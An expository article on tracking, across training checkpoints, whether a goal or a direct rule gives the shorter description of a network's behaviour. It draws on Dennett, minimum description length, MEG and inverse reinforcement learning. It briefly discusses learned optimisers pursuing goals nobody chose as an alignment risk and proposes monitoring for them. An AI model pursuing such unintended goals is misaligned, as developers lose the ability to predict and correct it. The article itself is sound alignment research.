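# Tracking during training when a goal describes a neural network's behaviour better than a rule

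## The measurement and the ideas behind it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the network does well at a task. There are two ways to describe the resulting behaviour. A direct map states what the network does in each situation, without mentioning aims. A goal-based description names something the network steers towards and assumes that it picks suitable actions, more or less reliably. Both can be accurate, but they usually differ in length, and which one is shorter may change during training.

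One proposal is to track that difference during training. Researchers would save copies of the weights at intervals, record what each copy does across the same set of situations, and calculate how many bits the best direct map and the best goal-based description each need. If the direct map is shorter at first and the goal-based description is shorter later, the hope is that the switch comes early enough to warn developers that the network has started to behave as if it had a stable goal. No one appears to have published the complete measurement.

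Interest in this measurement comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A network can learn a goal that nobody chose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may head for the red objects. Even *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which rejects any objective measure of goal-directedness, says that monitoring for goals that would otherwise go unnoticed is a key aim of alignment research.

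### A mouse in a maze

Suppose a network steers a simulated mouse through a maze of 25 squares, with cheese on one of them. At each step the network receives the positions of the mouse and the cheese and outputs a move up, down, left or right. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses a move in each situation. Whenever the mouse reaches the cheese, the training program records a reward, which is a number, and adjusts the network's weights so that moves leading to reward become more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

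The mouse can stand on any of 25 squares and the cheese on any of the other 24, which makes 600 situations. A policy table lists the move for each situation separately. Each entry is one of four moves and takes two bits, so the table takes 1,200 bits. Suppose the walls leave exactly one route between any two squares, so that every situation has a single best move. If the mouse always takes that move, anyone with the map can work out all 600 entries from "go to the cheese by the shortest route."

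### Stances and patterns

The idea that the same system can be described by a goal or by a rule owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace energy through the circuits. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player follows the program and assumes that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the player credits the machine with goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and information about the board, then works out the most rational move. Dennett requires only that such predictions succeed, and the player can make them without knowing whether the machine "really" has beliefs and desires. People can also switch stances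 to suit their purpose, so an opponent takes the intentional stance and a repairman takes the physical one.

The direct map in the proposal is only loosely related to the physical stance. Neither refers to goals, but a table of mouse moves contains no voltages or laws of nature.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tied predictive convenience to something countable, the number of bits needed to describe the data. His example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same process printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, but with different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" takes far fewer if there are few exceptions. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not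 anyone has found that description. The noisiest picture has no pattern by this criterion, because listing the exceptions makes the description at least as long as the dot-by-dot version.

By this criterion, a goal can be a real pattern in behaviour well before it gives a shorter description than a rule does. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern with a high error rate, while Brown uses a complicated pattern with a low one. Both make money, and Dennett sees no need to call either one wrong. Likewise, "heads for the cheese, with many mistakes" is a real pattern in the mouse's moves as soon as describing them that way takes fewer than 1,200 bits, even if some rule about turning right takes even fewer.

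Dennett's most dramatic example is a chess-playing computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under one fixed rule. Taking the intentional stance, which here means treating the computer as a chess player, makes it much easier to predict than computing trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. But this mostly saves computation. The rule of the Game of Life fits in a few lines, and together with the starting grid it determines everything that follows. Description length doesn't count running time, so describing a system by its goal could make it far easier to predict without making the description much shorter.

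### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle is a method for choosing between explanations of data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives its simplest form, a two-part code. The best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to record the data with its help. A crude hypothesis is cheap to state but leaves many errors to record. An elaborate one has the opposite problem. For the mouse, D is the list of 600 moves, and H is either a direct map or a goal together with a figure for how reliably the mouse pursues it.

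The second part needs a code length for every move, which depends on the probability that the hypothesis gave to that move. The code uses strings of 0s and 1s in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can always tell where one ends. If "0" is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, so it uses up half of all possible strings. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and one of length L uses up 2^(−L). These shares cannot add up to more than one, and probabilities add up to exactly one, so an outcome of probability p can be given a share of p. Then 2^(−L) = p, which means L = −log2 p. An outcome with probability one half takes one bit, an outcome with probability one eighth takes three, and a certain outcome takes none. Grünwald adds that if the probabilities are right, no other code is shorter on average. The lengths for individual moves can include fractions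 of a bit because rounding happens only once, for the whole sequence.

One of Grünwald's examples is a string of 10,000 binary digits in which about a fifth are 1s. A code that uses 2.32 bits for each 1 and 0.32 for each 0 compresses the string to roughly 7,200 bits. If the digits came from tosses of a fair coin, any code fixed in advance would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening the string by more than 20 bits.

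Basing code lengths on probability in the same way also works for Dennett's noisier pictures. Suppose a quarter of the 900 dots are wrong. Identifying each exception by its position takes nearly 10 bits, so the list of exceptions runs to about 2,200 bits, far more than the 900 needed to send the dots one by one. Code lengths based on probability take 0.415 bits for every dot that fits the pattern and 2 bits for every dot that does not. The total is about 730 bits, which is still less than 900 because the pattern is still there.

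Here is the same arithmetic for the mouse at three imaginary checkpoints. It uses invented lengths of 2 bits to name a direction, 4 bits to pick one of sixteen candidate goals, 10 bits to state a reliability, and 200 bits for a general route-finding procedure. Neither description's length includes the map of the maze.

| Imaginary checkpoint | Direct map (bits) | Goal-based (bits) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
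| Early: goes right 80% of the time, which happens to be the best move 30% of the time | 635 | 1,408 | −773 |
| Middle: takes the best move 60% of the time, with no simple habit | 1,200 | 1,177 | +23 |
| Late: takes the best move 95% of the time | 1,200 | 433 | +767 |

At the late checkpoint, for instance, the mouse makes 570 best moves at 0.074 bits each and 30 mistakes at 5.9 bits each, for a total of about 219 bits. Stating the goal, the reliability and the route-finder adds another 214 bits.

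The last column shows the description gap, which is the description length of the best direct map minus that of the best goal-based description. It is positive when the goal-based description is shorter. The crossover is the point in training where the gap changes sign, which in this example is a little before the middle checkpoint. "Best" has to mean the best anyone has found. If someone found a 900-bit rule for the middle checkpoint, the gap there would turn negative.

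The example also shows how much the result depends on the set-up. If the route-finder is assigned 250 bits instead of 200, the middle gap becomes −27 and the crossover comes later. Grünwald warns more generally that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another.

If the maze is enlarged to 100 squares, there are 9,900 situations and the policy table takes 19,800 bits, while the goal, reliability and route-finder still take about 214. In the small maze, the mouse had to find the best move about 58% of the time before the goal-based description became shorter than the table. In the large one, about 33% is enough, and blind guessing would already give 25%. So when the number of recorded situations is large, the sign of the gap is weak evidence that the behaviour follows the goal, and the saving per move is a better measure of how closely it does.

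Counting the length of the goal itself does rule out one trivial kind of goal. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any object, even a bottle cap, can be described as pursuing the goal of doing exactly what it does. For the mouse, such a goal would have to list all 600 moves, so it would be as long as the table.

### Two meanings of "mechanistic"

People often call the direct map a mechanistic description, but "mechanistic" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Applied to the direct map, it means a table or a set of short rules for behaviour, which could be correct for two networks that work quite differently inside. It can also refer to a circuit account, which explains how particular weights and activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output) produce the behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* uses the word in the internal sense,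 for methods that look for goals in a model's states.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018), which turned Dennett's stances into a formal comparison, discusses the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. A mechanistic account of the network would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. If a goal is compared with the network's internals in this way, almost any large network that is good at something will look goal-directed. The description gap instead compares the goal with the shortest direct map of the behaviour, which may be much smaller than the weights. The paper also discusses a thermostat, for which the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally long.

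### Why expect a crossover at all

The larger maze shows part of the reason. A table needs a new entry for every new situation, while a statement of the goal, plus a general method for reaching it, can stay the same size however large the environment becomes. The goal description must also record the agent's mistakes, but a competent agent makes few. If a policy follows no simple rule and no simple goal, neither kind of description is much shorter than the table.

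This explains why goal-directed behaviour would have a short description, but not why training should produce it. The usual argument for that comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who use the term mesa-optimisers for trained networks that search for actions or plans that score well on some internal objective. Some tasks demand very complicated policies, but training methods tend to favour simple solutions, partly through explicit penalties on complexity and partly through the design of the networks. A network that contains a search procedure is a compressed form of the policy it carries out, because its weights only have to encode how to search. They give the example of a single long maze, where a general maze-solving algorithm takes far fewer bits to write down than a list of every turn. If the bias towards short programs is strong enough, training on that one maze could produce a network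 that solves all mazes.

They also sketch a model of how varied environments push in the same direction. Let an environment contain N kinds of problem, each requiring a different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching on the spot, and must spread the rest over all N problems as ready-made habits. Each problem then receives

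(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the habits get thinner and search becomes the better investment.

Hubinger and colleagues use this to compare environments, but with one more assumption it can also address timing. Suppose search has a start-up cost c and then costs k per bit, so that f(x) = c + kx. Then, when N is larger than k, search gives more than habits once P exceeds cN / (N − k). With c = 1,000 and k = 10, the switch comes at P = 1,111 in an environment with 100 kinds of problem and at P = 2,000 in one with 20. With 10 or fewer kinds, it never comes. The switch therefore happens during training, and earlier in more varied environments. However, this is a toy extension of a toy model, and the abruptness of the change comes entirely from the assumed start-up cost.

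Hubinger and colleagues themselves list several good reasons to doubt that real training works this way. Training moves by small local improvements, so it can miss a search algorithm that brings no benefit until most of it is in place. A penalty on computing time favours rules worked out in advance over search. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have simple rules for perfect play and give no reason to search. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* mentions other researchers who think the whole argument from training's biases is badly flawed and that learned optimisers are implausible in the most common kinds of network.

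Even if the argument holds, it is about the network's internals, while the description gap is about its behaviour. A network with a compact internal planner and a simple goal would have a short goal-based description, but finding such a description doesn't show that the network contains a planner. For example, AlphaGo's policy network plays strong Go without any tree search, and "it wants to win" still predicts a good deal of what it does.

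### Describing the world instead of the policy

A similar-sounding result is easy to mistake for this one. The researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, proved that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world cheaper to encode under a particular model. Utility here is a number that scores how desirable each state of the world is. Given a utility function u over states X, define a probability model M with

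P(X | M) = e^(αu(X)) / Z,

where α is any positive constant and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Desirable states are then probable under M, and probable states have short codes. Turning a pile of lumber into a house shortens the code for the world, provided the code comes from a model that expects houses.

Wentworth's theorem is about shortening the description of the world's state, in a code that the preferences fix beforehand, while the proposal is about shortening the description of the agent's behaviour. One description can be short when the other is long. A mouse that always reaches the cheese by a different, erratic route leaves the world in a state that takes few bits to describe under the "cheese reached" model, but its moves take many bits to record. A mouse that only ever goes right has a policy of a few bits and may never get near the cheese. The theorem therefore gives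 no direct reason to expect the description gap to rise.

### Watching a network develop

The habit of comparing checkpoints comes from developmental interpretability, a research programme that took shape around 2023. Most interpretability research analyses a finished network, but this programme studies how internal structure forms during training. Its working hypothesis is that much of this structure appears in phase transitions, which are rapid changes from one stable kind of behaviour or internal structure to another. A well-known candidate is grokking, in which a network abruptly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. To detect such transitions, researchers use quantities from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning trades accuracy against complexity. The safety argument is that people can extrapolate gradual change, so they most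 need warning of sudden change. In the best case, developers could intervene or stop a training run when a dangerous capability or a misaligned value begins to form. The description gap would add to this programme a behavioural measurement aimed specifically at goals.

Several published methods do part of what this measurement does. Orseau and colleagues score goals against direct maps, but only for paths through a small grid world where the experimenter could dictate the moves. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure that works whether or not the utility function is known in advance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) examines the internals of policies in more complex environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves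 on a grid with the optimal ones and also examines its internal states. None of these appears to measure both descriptions of the same network in bits at successive checkpoints.

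## Scoring a goal against a rule

Orseau and colleagues developed a way to score both kinds of description of a single piece of behaviour on one scale. They call a system a "device" when they describe it by a direct map, and an "agent" when they describe it by a goal. These are names for descriptions, so one system can be both. Each description's score is the probability it assigns to the moves the system made.

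The test world is a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves through it one square at a time. The test involves no neural network or training.

### Devices and agents as mixtures

Nobody knows in advance which rule or which goal is the right one, so Orseau and colleagues average the probabilities that many of each give to the moves:

M_d(moves) = Σ w_d · d(moves)

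M_g(moves) = Σ w_u · π_u(moves)

Here d is one candidate rule, π_u is the behaviour expected of an agent with goal u, and each set of weights w adds up to one. Statisticians call such an average a mixture. A hypothesis with weight w contributes w times its own probability to the sum, so the mixture's code length is at most −log2 w bits longer than that hypothesis's own. Those −log2 w bits play the role of L(H) in the two-part code L(H) + L(D | H), so the mixture's code length is close to that of the two-part code.

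The device rules in the grid world depend only on what the triangle is facing (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons) and which way it last moved. That makes 24 contexts, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each, for example "keep going, but turn when there is a wall ahead." There are 4^24 such rules, about 280 trillion. Their average has a simple form, which also allows for unreliable rules. If the triangle has been in a context T times and made a particular move on k of them, the average gives that move a probability of (k + 1) / (T + 4) the next time. The first move in a new context therefore takes 2 bits to encode. If the triangle keeps repeating that move, the next three take 1.32, 1 and 0.81 bits, and later ones take even fewer.

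An agent hypothesis consists of a goal, a planner and an error rate. Each of the four possible goals is to reach a particular balloon, and all four get equal weight. The planner uses the map to calculate the value of each move from each square, with a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon and 0 for everything else, and later rewards worth less. The error rate ε is the probability that the agent takes a move other than the best ones. Otherwise it takes one of the best moves, choosing at random if several are equally good.

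The mixture averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If T⁺ of the T moves were best moves, the ε part of the calculation contributes a probability of

1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)],

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose which T⁺ of the T moves were the good ones. Each choice among equally good or equally bad moves adds a further factor. A flawless run of 20 moves, with a single best move every time, has a probability of 1/21. Adding 2 bits to name the balloon gives a total of about 6.4 bits. The device mixture spends the same 6.4 bits on just one context that comes up six times and always gets the same response. Like the policy table, it has to pay for every context separately.

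### The posterior odds are a description gap

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent, given its moves, is then

P(agent | moves) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The odds of agent against device are M_g / M_d. Taking logarithms gives

log2(odds) = (−log2 M_d) − (−log2 M_g).

The right-hand side is the description gap, except that it uses a weighted average over hypotheses instead of the single best one. If the gap is G bits, the posterior probability of an agent is 1 / (1 + 2^(−G)). A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and each extra bit doubles the odds.

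So plotting this posterior over training would show the description gap in another form, but less usefully. Once the gap exceeds about ten bits in either direction, the posterior is practically 0 or 1, and any further change in the gap is invisible.

### Results in the grid world

The lengths in the original results are in nats, which use natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The last column of this table converts the differences to bits.

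| Path of the triangle | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | −28.1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | −36.7 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | +9.9 |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | +16.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | −3.6 |
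| Changes goal midway, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | +49.3 |
| Changes goal midway, switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | −39.9 |

For the straight run to the magenta balloon, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, or 9.9 bits after dividing by 0.693. The odds are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of the agent description, which is a posterior of 99.9%. However, neither total includes the planner, the map or the definition of the contexts, and adding ten bits for the planner would reverse the result.

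Running in circles is the opposite case. A loop of four turns uses four contexts, and by the formula above, 25 steps spread evenly over them should take about 18.1 nats, close to the reported 18.01. The agent description takes 37.48 nats, which is worse than the 34.7 needed to guess blindly among four moves with no description.

The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. The agent description still wins, and Orseau and colleagues put this down to how hard the blue balloon is to reach: few reactive rules would ever get there. (For the wall-following path, the posterior they print implies a smaller gap than their likelihoods do. Both favour the device.)

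The random path is the most instructive of the simple ones. It follows no rule, yet its posterior is 92% for the device. Blind guessing would have a loss of 138.6 nats, lower than that of either description, so the device is favoured only because it fits less badly than the alternative. Anyone who looked at the posterior alone would conclude that a random policy follows a rule. An untrained network often behaves more or less randomly, so the first checkpoints of a training run could easily produce the same misleading posterior.

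### A poor goal model can hide a goal

The last two rows of the table describe the same path. The triangle appears to head for one balloon and then turns back towards another. If the agent must keep one goal throughout, half of its moves look like mistakes, and the odds are about a trillion to one against the agent description. If the agent can switch goals, the odds are hundreds of trillions to one in favour of that description.

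Orseau and colleagues allow for changes of goal by giving the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of switching at step t. With four goals, a switch adds ln(t + 1) + ln 4 nats to the description length, which is about 4.4 nats at step 20. Including the switch saved 62 nats. The device description had scored better than the single-goal agent only because that agent was the wrong model of how this triangle pursues goals.

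This seems to me the paper's most important result for monitoring training. A negative gap means that the goals people thought to try, combined with the kinds of planning and error they thought to allow, did worse than the rules. It is much weaker evidence that the system has no goal.

The model of mistakes matters as much as the list of goals. Using a constant error rate ε means assuming that the system is equally reliable everywhere. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the share of optimal moves fell steadily as the distance to the goal grew, up to about 20 steps, and was also lower on grids that were larger or had more obstacles. An agent model with a fixed ε would overestimate the error rate near the goal and underestimate it far away, wasting bits in both places. Early checkpoints are likely to be unevenly reliable in the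 same way.

### Fitting a goal that nobody listed

With only four balloons, the list of candidate goals is short. For a trained network, the candidates usually have to be inferred from its behaviour, and the standard tool for this is inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

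The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls inferring a reward function from behaviour inherently ill-posed, because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. Other differences between reward functions do change the best policy, but perhaps only in situations that the data never covered.

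The ambiguity has a limited effect on the description gap, because two reward functions that predict the recorded moves equally well give the same L(D | H), and the shorter one is chosen. But the gap can be large and positive even if the goal has been misidentified.

Gleave and Toyer compare two ways to fit a reward function. Bayesian methods, which Orseau and colleagues adapted, assign a probability to every candidate reward function, but they had only worked in fairly simple environments. Maximum causal entropy methods look for a single reward function. They model the system as maximising its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, so every move has some probability and a bad move counts as a random mistake. Without that bonus, one mistake would have probability zero and an infinite code length. These methods have scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements.

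Fitting can also allow for changes of goal. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) fits several reward functions at once, plus a small network that estimates which one is active at each step. One of its data sets records ten thirsty mice exploring a maze of 127 nodes for seven hours in the dark. As with the switching triangle, allowing more than one goal improved the fit. On paths held back from the fitting, the average log-likelihood per move was −0.871 with one goal and −0.646 with three, where closer to zero is better. The three goals looked like seeking water, going home and exploring.

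However, these scores are not code lengths, because the network that estimates the active goal sees the current move as well as the earlier ones. It can therefore pick whichever goal fits the move that the model is supposed to predict, which someone decoding the message would not have yet. Adding goals also kept improving the fit. On recordings of a robot arm, the score rose from −1.81 with two goals to −0.82 with six and showed no sign of levelling off, although with more than four goals the segments became too brief to interpret. A description that can switch goals without penalty can fit almost anything, so the penalty for each switch in the grid world is very important.

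*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* applies rule-based models to the same mice. These models predict the next move from the last few places the mouse visited, and are scored in bits per action. On the maze data, Sheng and colleagues compare their goal-based model only with other goal-based models. The two kinds of model were therefore tested on the same animals in separate papers, using different scores that can't be compared directly.

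### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start from the same idea of Dennett's but propose a different score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising that function.

That hypothesis has to cover incompetent agents too. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. Randomness here means entropy, the average number of nats or bits needed to record the policy's choices. The result is a family of model policies that runs from the worst possible performance, through blind guessing, to the best. MEG uses whichever member q predicts the real policy π most accurately:

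MEG = max over q of E_π [ Σ ( log q(move | situation) − log(1 / number of moves) ) ].

The sum runs over the decisions in an episode, and E_π is the average over what the real policy does.

In the first example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor in the family also gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is −0.50 nats. A coin flip would average −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats, or one bit.

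In an environment with many steps, each model policy chooses moves with probability proportional to e^(βQ). Q measures how good a move is, taking account of what the same policy will do later, and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy guesses blindly, and as β grows it approaches the optimum. When the utility function is known, the algorithm only has to find β:

1. Start with some β and calculate the model policy, working backwards from the last step.
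2. Compare the expected utility of the real policy with that of the model policy.
3. Raise β if the real policy earns more, lower it if it earns less, and repeat until the two agree.

The accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this search cannot get stuck at a worse value. Adjusting β also stops the score from depending on the scale of the utility function. Without this adjustment, the usual maximum-entropy formula gives the mouse that always finds the cheese a score of −0.13 for one utility function and −0.018 for the same function with every value doubled, although the preferences are identical.

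Because β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same MEG as one that always reaches it. Both results are equally unlikely to be accidents. MacDermott and colleagues note that multiplying by a sign would distinguish the two cases.

When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. The class might be every function of some target variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, or every function that a small neural network can represent. With a neural network, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with β. This search can stop below the highest score, so its result is a lower bound on MEG.

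### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. Wind pushes the agent an extra square upwards 30% of the time. The goal gives a reward of +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

One experiment made the goal easier by enlarging it in steps from one square to four. For policies that were optimal for each version, MEG for the true reward was 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, while MEG for a fitted utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The fitted function scored higher on the larger goals because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so "reach these nearby squares" describes it better than the reward it was optimal for. A monitor that reported the best-fitting goal would have reported a narrower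 one than the designers specified. The search also failed to find the best utility function for the one-square goal, where the fitted function scored 34.3, less than the true reward's 37.8.

The other experiment made the policy worse by mixing in random moves. MEG fell towards zero, as it should, but very unevenly. At the lowest setting, ε = 0.1, it was only 2.4 for the true reward, compared with 26.1 for the fitted utility function. This difference is striking for a policy that still follows the optimal one most of the time, but MacDermott and colleagues do not dwell on it.

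A likely explanation is that the model policies make the wrong kind of mistake. They make serious errors much less often than minor ones, whereas the random moves mixed into a policy lead towards the cliff as often as anywhere else. The only way to make those steps unsurprising is to lower β until the model is close to guessing. A model that gave wrong moves a total probability of one in ten, however serious they were, would keep about 69% of the improvement over guessing on each four-way choice. For the optimal policy, 69% of 37.8 is roughly 26, close to what the fitted function achieved. If this explanation is right, even the correct goal can look nearly useless when it is paired with the wrong model of errors.

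### What MEG competes against

MEG compares a goal with the uniform random policy, which gives every available move the same probability, rather than with a rule. It avoids trivial goals by restricting which variables the utility function may depend on. MEG does not penalise complicated utility functions, though MacDermott and colleagues mention this as an alternative.

Both differences matter for the description gap, which works out as

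gap = (bits the goal saves over blind guessing) − (bits to state the goal) − (net bits the best direct map saves over blind guessing).

MEG corresponds to the first term alone. If the mouse always goes to the cheese over 100 trials, its MEG is as high as it can be, and the goal saves 100 bits over coin flips. But the rule "left if the cheese is on the left, right if it is on the right" is a table with two one-bit entries, so it saves 98 bits after subtracting the two bits needed to describe it. After subtracting the bits needed to describe the goal as well, the gap between goal and rule is about zero, and it stays there with more trials.

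We can do the same calculation with real results from the roundabout trip to the blue balloon. Encoding its 66 moves by blind guessing would take 132 bits. The agent description saves 28.1 of those bits, even after counting the bits needed to state its goal and error rate, and the device description saves 11.5. If we compared the agent description only with random behaviour, we would attribute all 28.1 bits to the goal, although short-sighted reactions account for 11.5 of them.

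MEG can never be negative, so a plot of it over training has no crossover. It would rise as the network got better at affecting the outcome, whether through planning or reflexes. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show when a goal starts to describe the network's behaviour better than a rule does.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* uses a similar baseline. It takes the probability of getting a policy by picking a random reward function and solving for a near-optimal policy, then divides that by the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. In an appendix, Xu and Rivera call random policies "a very poor baseline" for highly coherent ones and suggest a chain of intermediate baselines. They also describe the device mixture of Orseau and colleagues as more elegant than their own approximation. They estimate the ratio with a trained classifier, which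 can be unreliable. When they altered 70 to 80 actions in policies for a simulated taxi so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers still rated the policies about as goal-directed as before.

A third possible baseline is the system's own ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's actual performance with what it would achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 0 means random and 1 means fully goal-directed, so a weak model that does its best can score 1. Unlike the description gap, this measure distinguishes a lack of effort from a lack of ability, but it needs a known task and separate tests of the relevant abilities.

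### A procedure for checkpoints

Applying these methods throughout a training run mostly requires keeping everything except the network fixed between measurements. The following procedure combines the parts of them that worked.

1. **Fix the test situations before training starts.** MEG averages over the situations that a policy brings about, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early move takes them to different places. Placing every checkpoint in the same situations avoids this. The situations also need to tell the goals apart. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is indistinguishable from seeking cheese. Where every move is equally good for a goal, the goal predicts nothing.

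2. **Fix the two classes of model, with all their code lengths.** The direct maps should include the full table, short reactive rules and rules with some memory. The goal-based class needs a list or family of goals, a planner, more than one model of mistakes, and a price for switching goals. Both classes may use only information that would be available before the move. If someone later thinks of a better rule or a better goal, every checkpoint needs a new score.

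3. **Record the same number of moves at every checkpoint.** Suppose that the goal-based description takes 40 bits more to state than the best rule but saves 0.05 bits more per move. With 600 recorded moves the gap is −10 bits, and with 1,000 it is +10. Nothing about the network has changed.

4. **Calculate three lengths for each checkpoint:** the best direct map, the best goal-based description and blind guessing. If neither description beats blind guessing, the sign of the gap has no meaning.

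5. **Plot the gap in total bits and in bits per action.** The total gives the crossover, and the figure per action makes it possible to compare environments of different sizes.

The separate lengths belong on the plot as well, because the gap can rise either when the goal-based description gets shorter or when the direct map gets longer. In the invented example of the mouse and the 600 situations, the gap rose by 796 bits between the early and middle checkpoints. The goal-based description shrank by only 231 bits, while the direct map grew by 565 bits as the mouse lost its simple habit of going right.

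## Does the result depend on the observer?

To calculate a description gap, researchers have to choose which rules and goals to compare, and how many bits each one takes to state. If those choices determine whether a goal or a rule comes out as the better description, the gap depends more on the person measuring it than on the network. Several arguments suggest that it does, and some are more serious than others.

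### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, argued that we learn almost nothing about a system when we hear that it maximises a utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

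The first premise can be proved briefly. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the system does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise, so the policy gets the highest possible score at every step. Shah illustrates the second premise with a robot that just twitches. The robot perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the exact consequences of its twitching and 0 to everything else, but it isn't trying to twitch for as long as possible, a goal that might make it dangerous.

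The argument is sound, and the *Comment* accepts it but replies that the length of the description matters. A Python program that predicts the robot by printing "twitch" over and over is very short. One that models the whole world and then picks whatever action maximises the contrived utility function is much longer and predicts no better. Nobody could write down that utility function without already knowing the twitches.

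Shah answered that this test is too broad. Many people without technical training find it easiest to think of their laptop as wanting things, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another participant replied that a mouse should count as goal-directed too, and that danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. The laptop example still shows a weakness in any practical version of the test, because a goal will look like the best description to anyone who can't think of a good rule.

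Contrived goals are less of a problem for the description gap. Like the bottle cap's goal, a contrived goal has to specify the whole behaviour, so its description can be nearly as short as the direct map's but not shorter.

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of alignment, has proposed a stricter definition. Contrived beliefs can make a policy optimal just as contrived goals can, because any policy is optimal for an agent convinced that every other move leads to disaster. So Kosoy charges for the complexity of both. The policy must also do hard work to be optimal, meaning that no cheap policy would do equally well. Formally, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

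C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

Here C measures complexity, and D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a default that favours simple environments. The score g is the complexity of the simplest policy that would do as well, minus the complexity of the goal and D(ζ). Suppose that the simplest policy that reaches the cheese as fast as the mouse has a complexity of 500 bits, the goal has a complexity of 4 bits, and D(ζ) for the beliefs about the maze is 100 bits. Then g is 396 bits. If the goal is instead "make exactly these moves", it is about as complex as the policy itself, so nothing is left after the subtraction. The twitching robot can't score highly under any goal, because its own policy is one of those that do as well, and that policy has almost no complexity.

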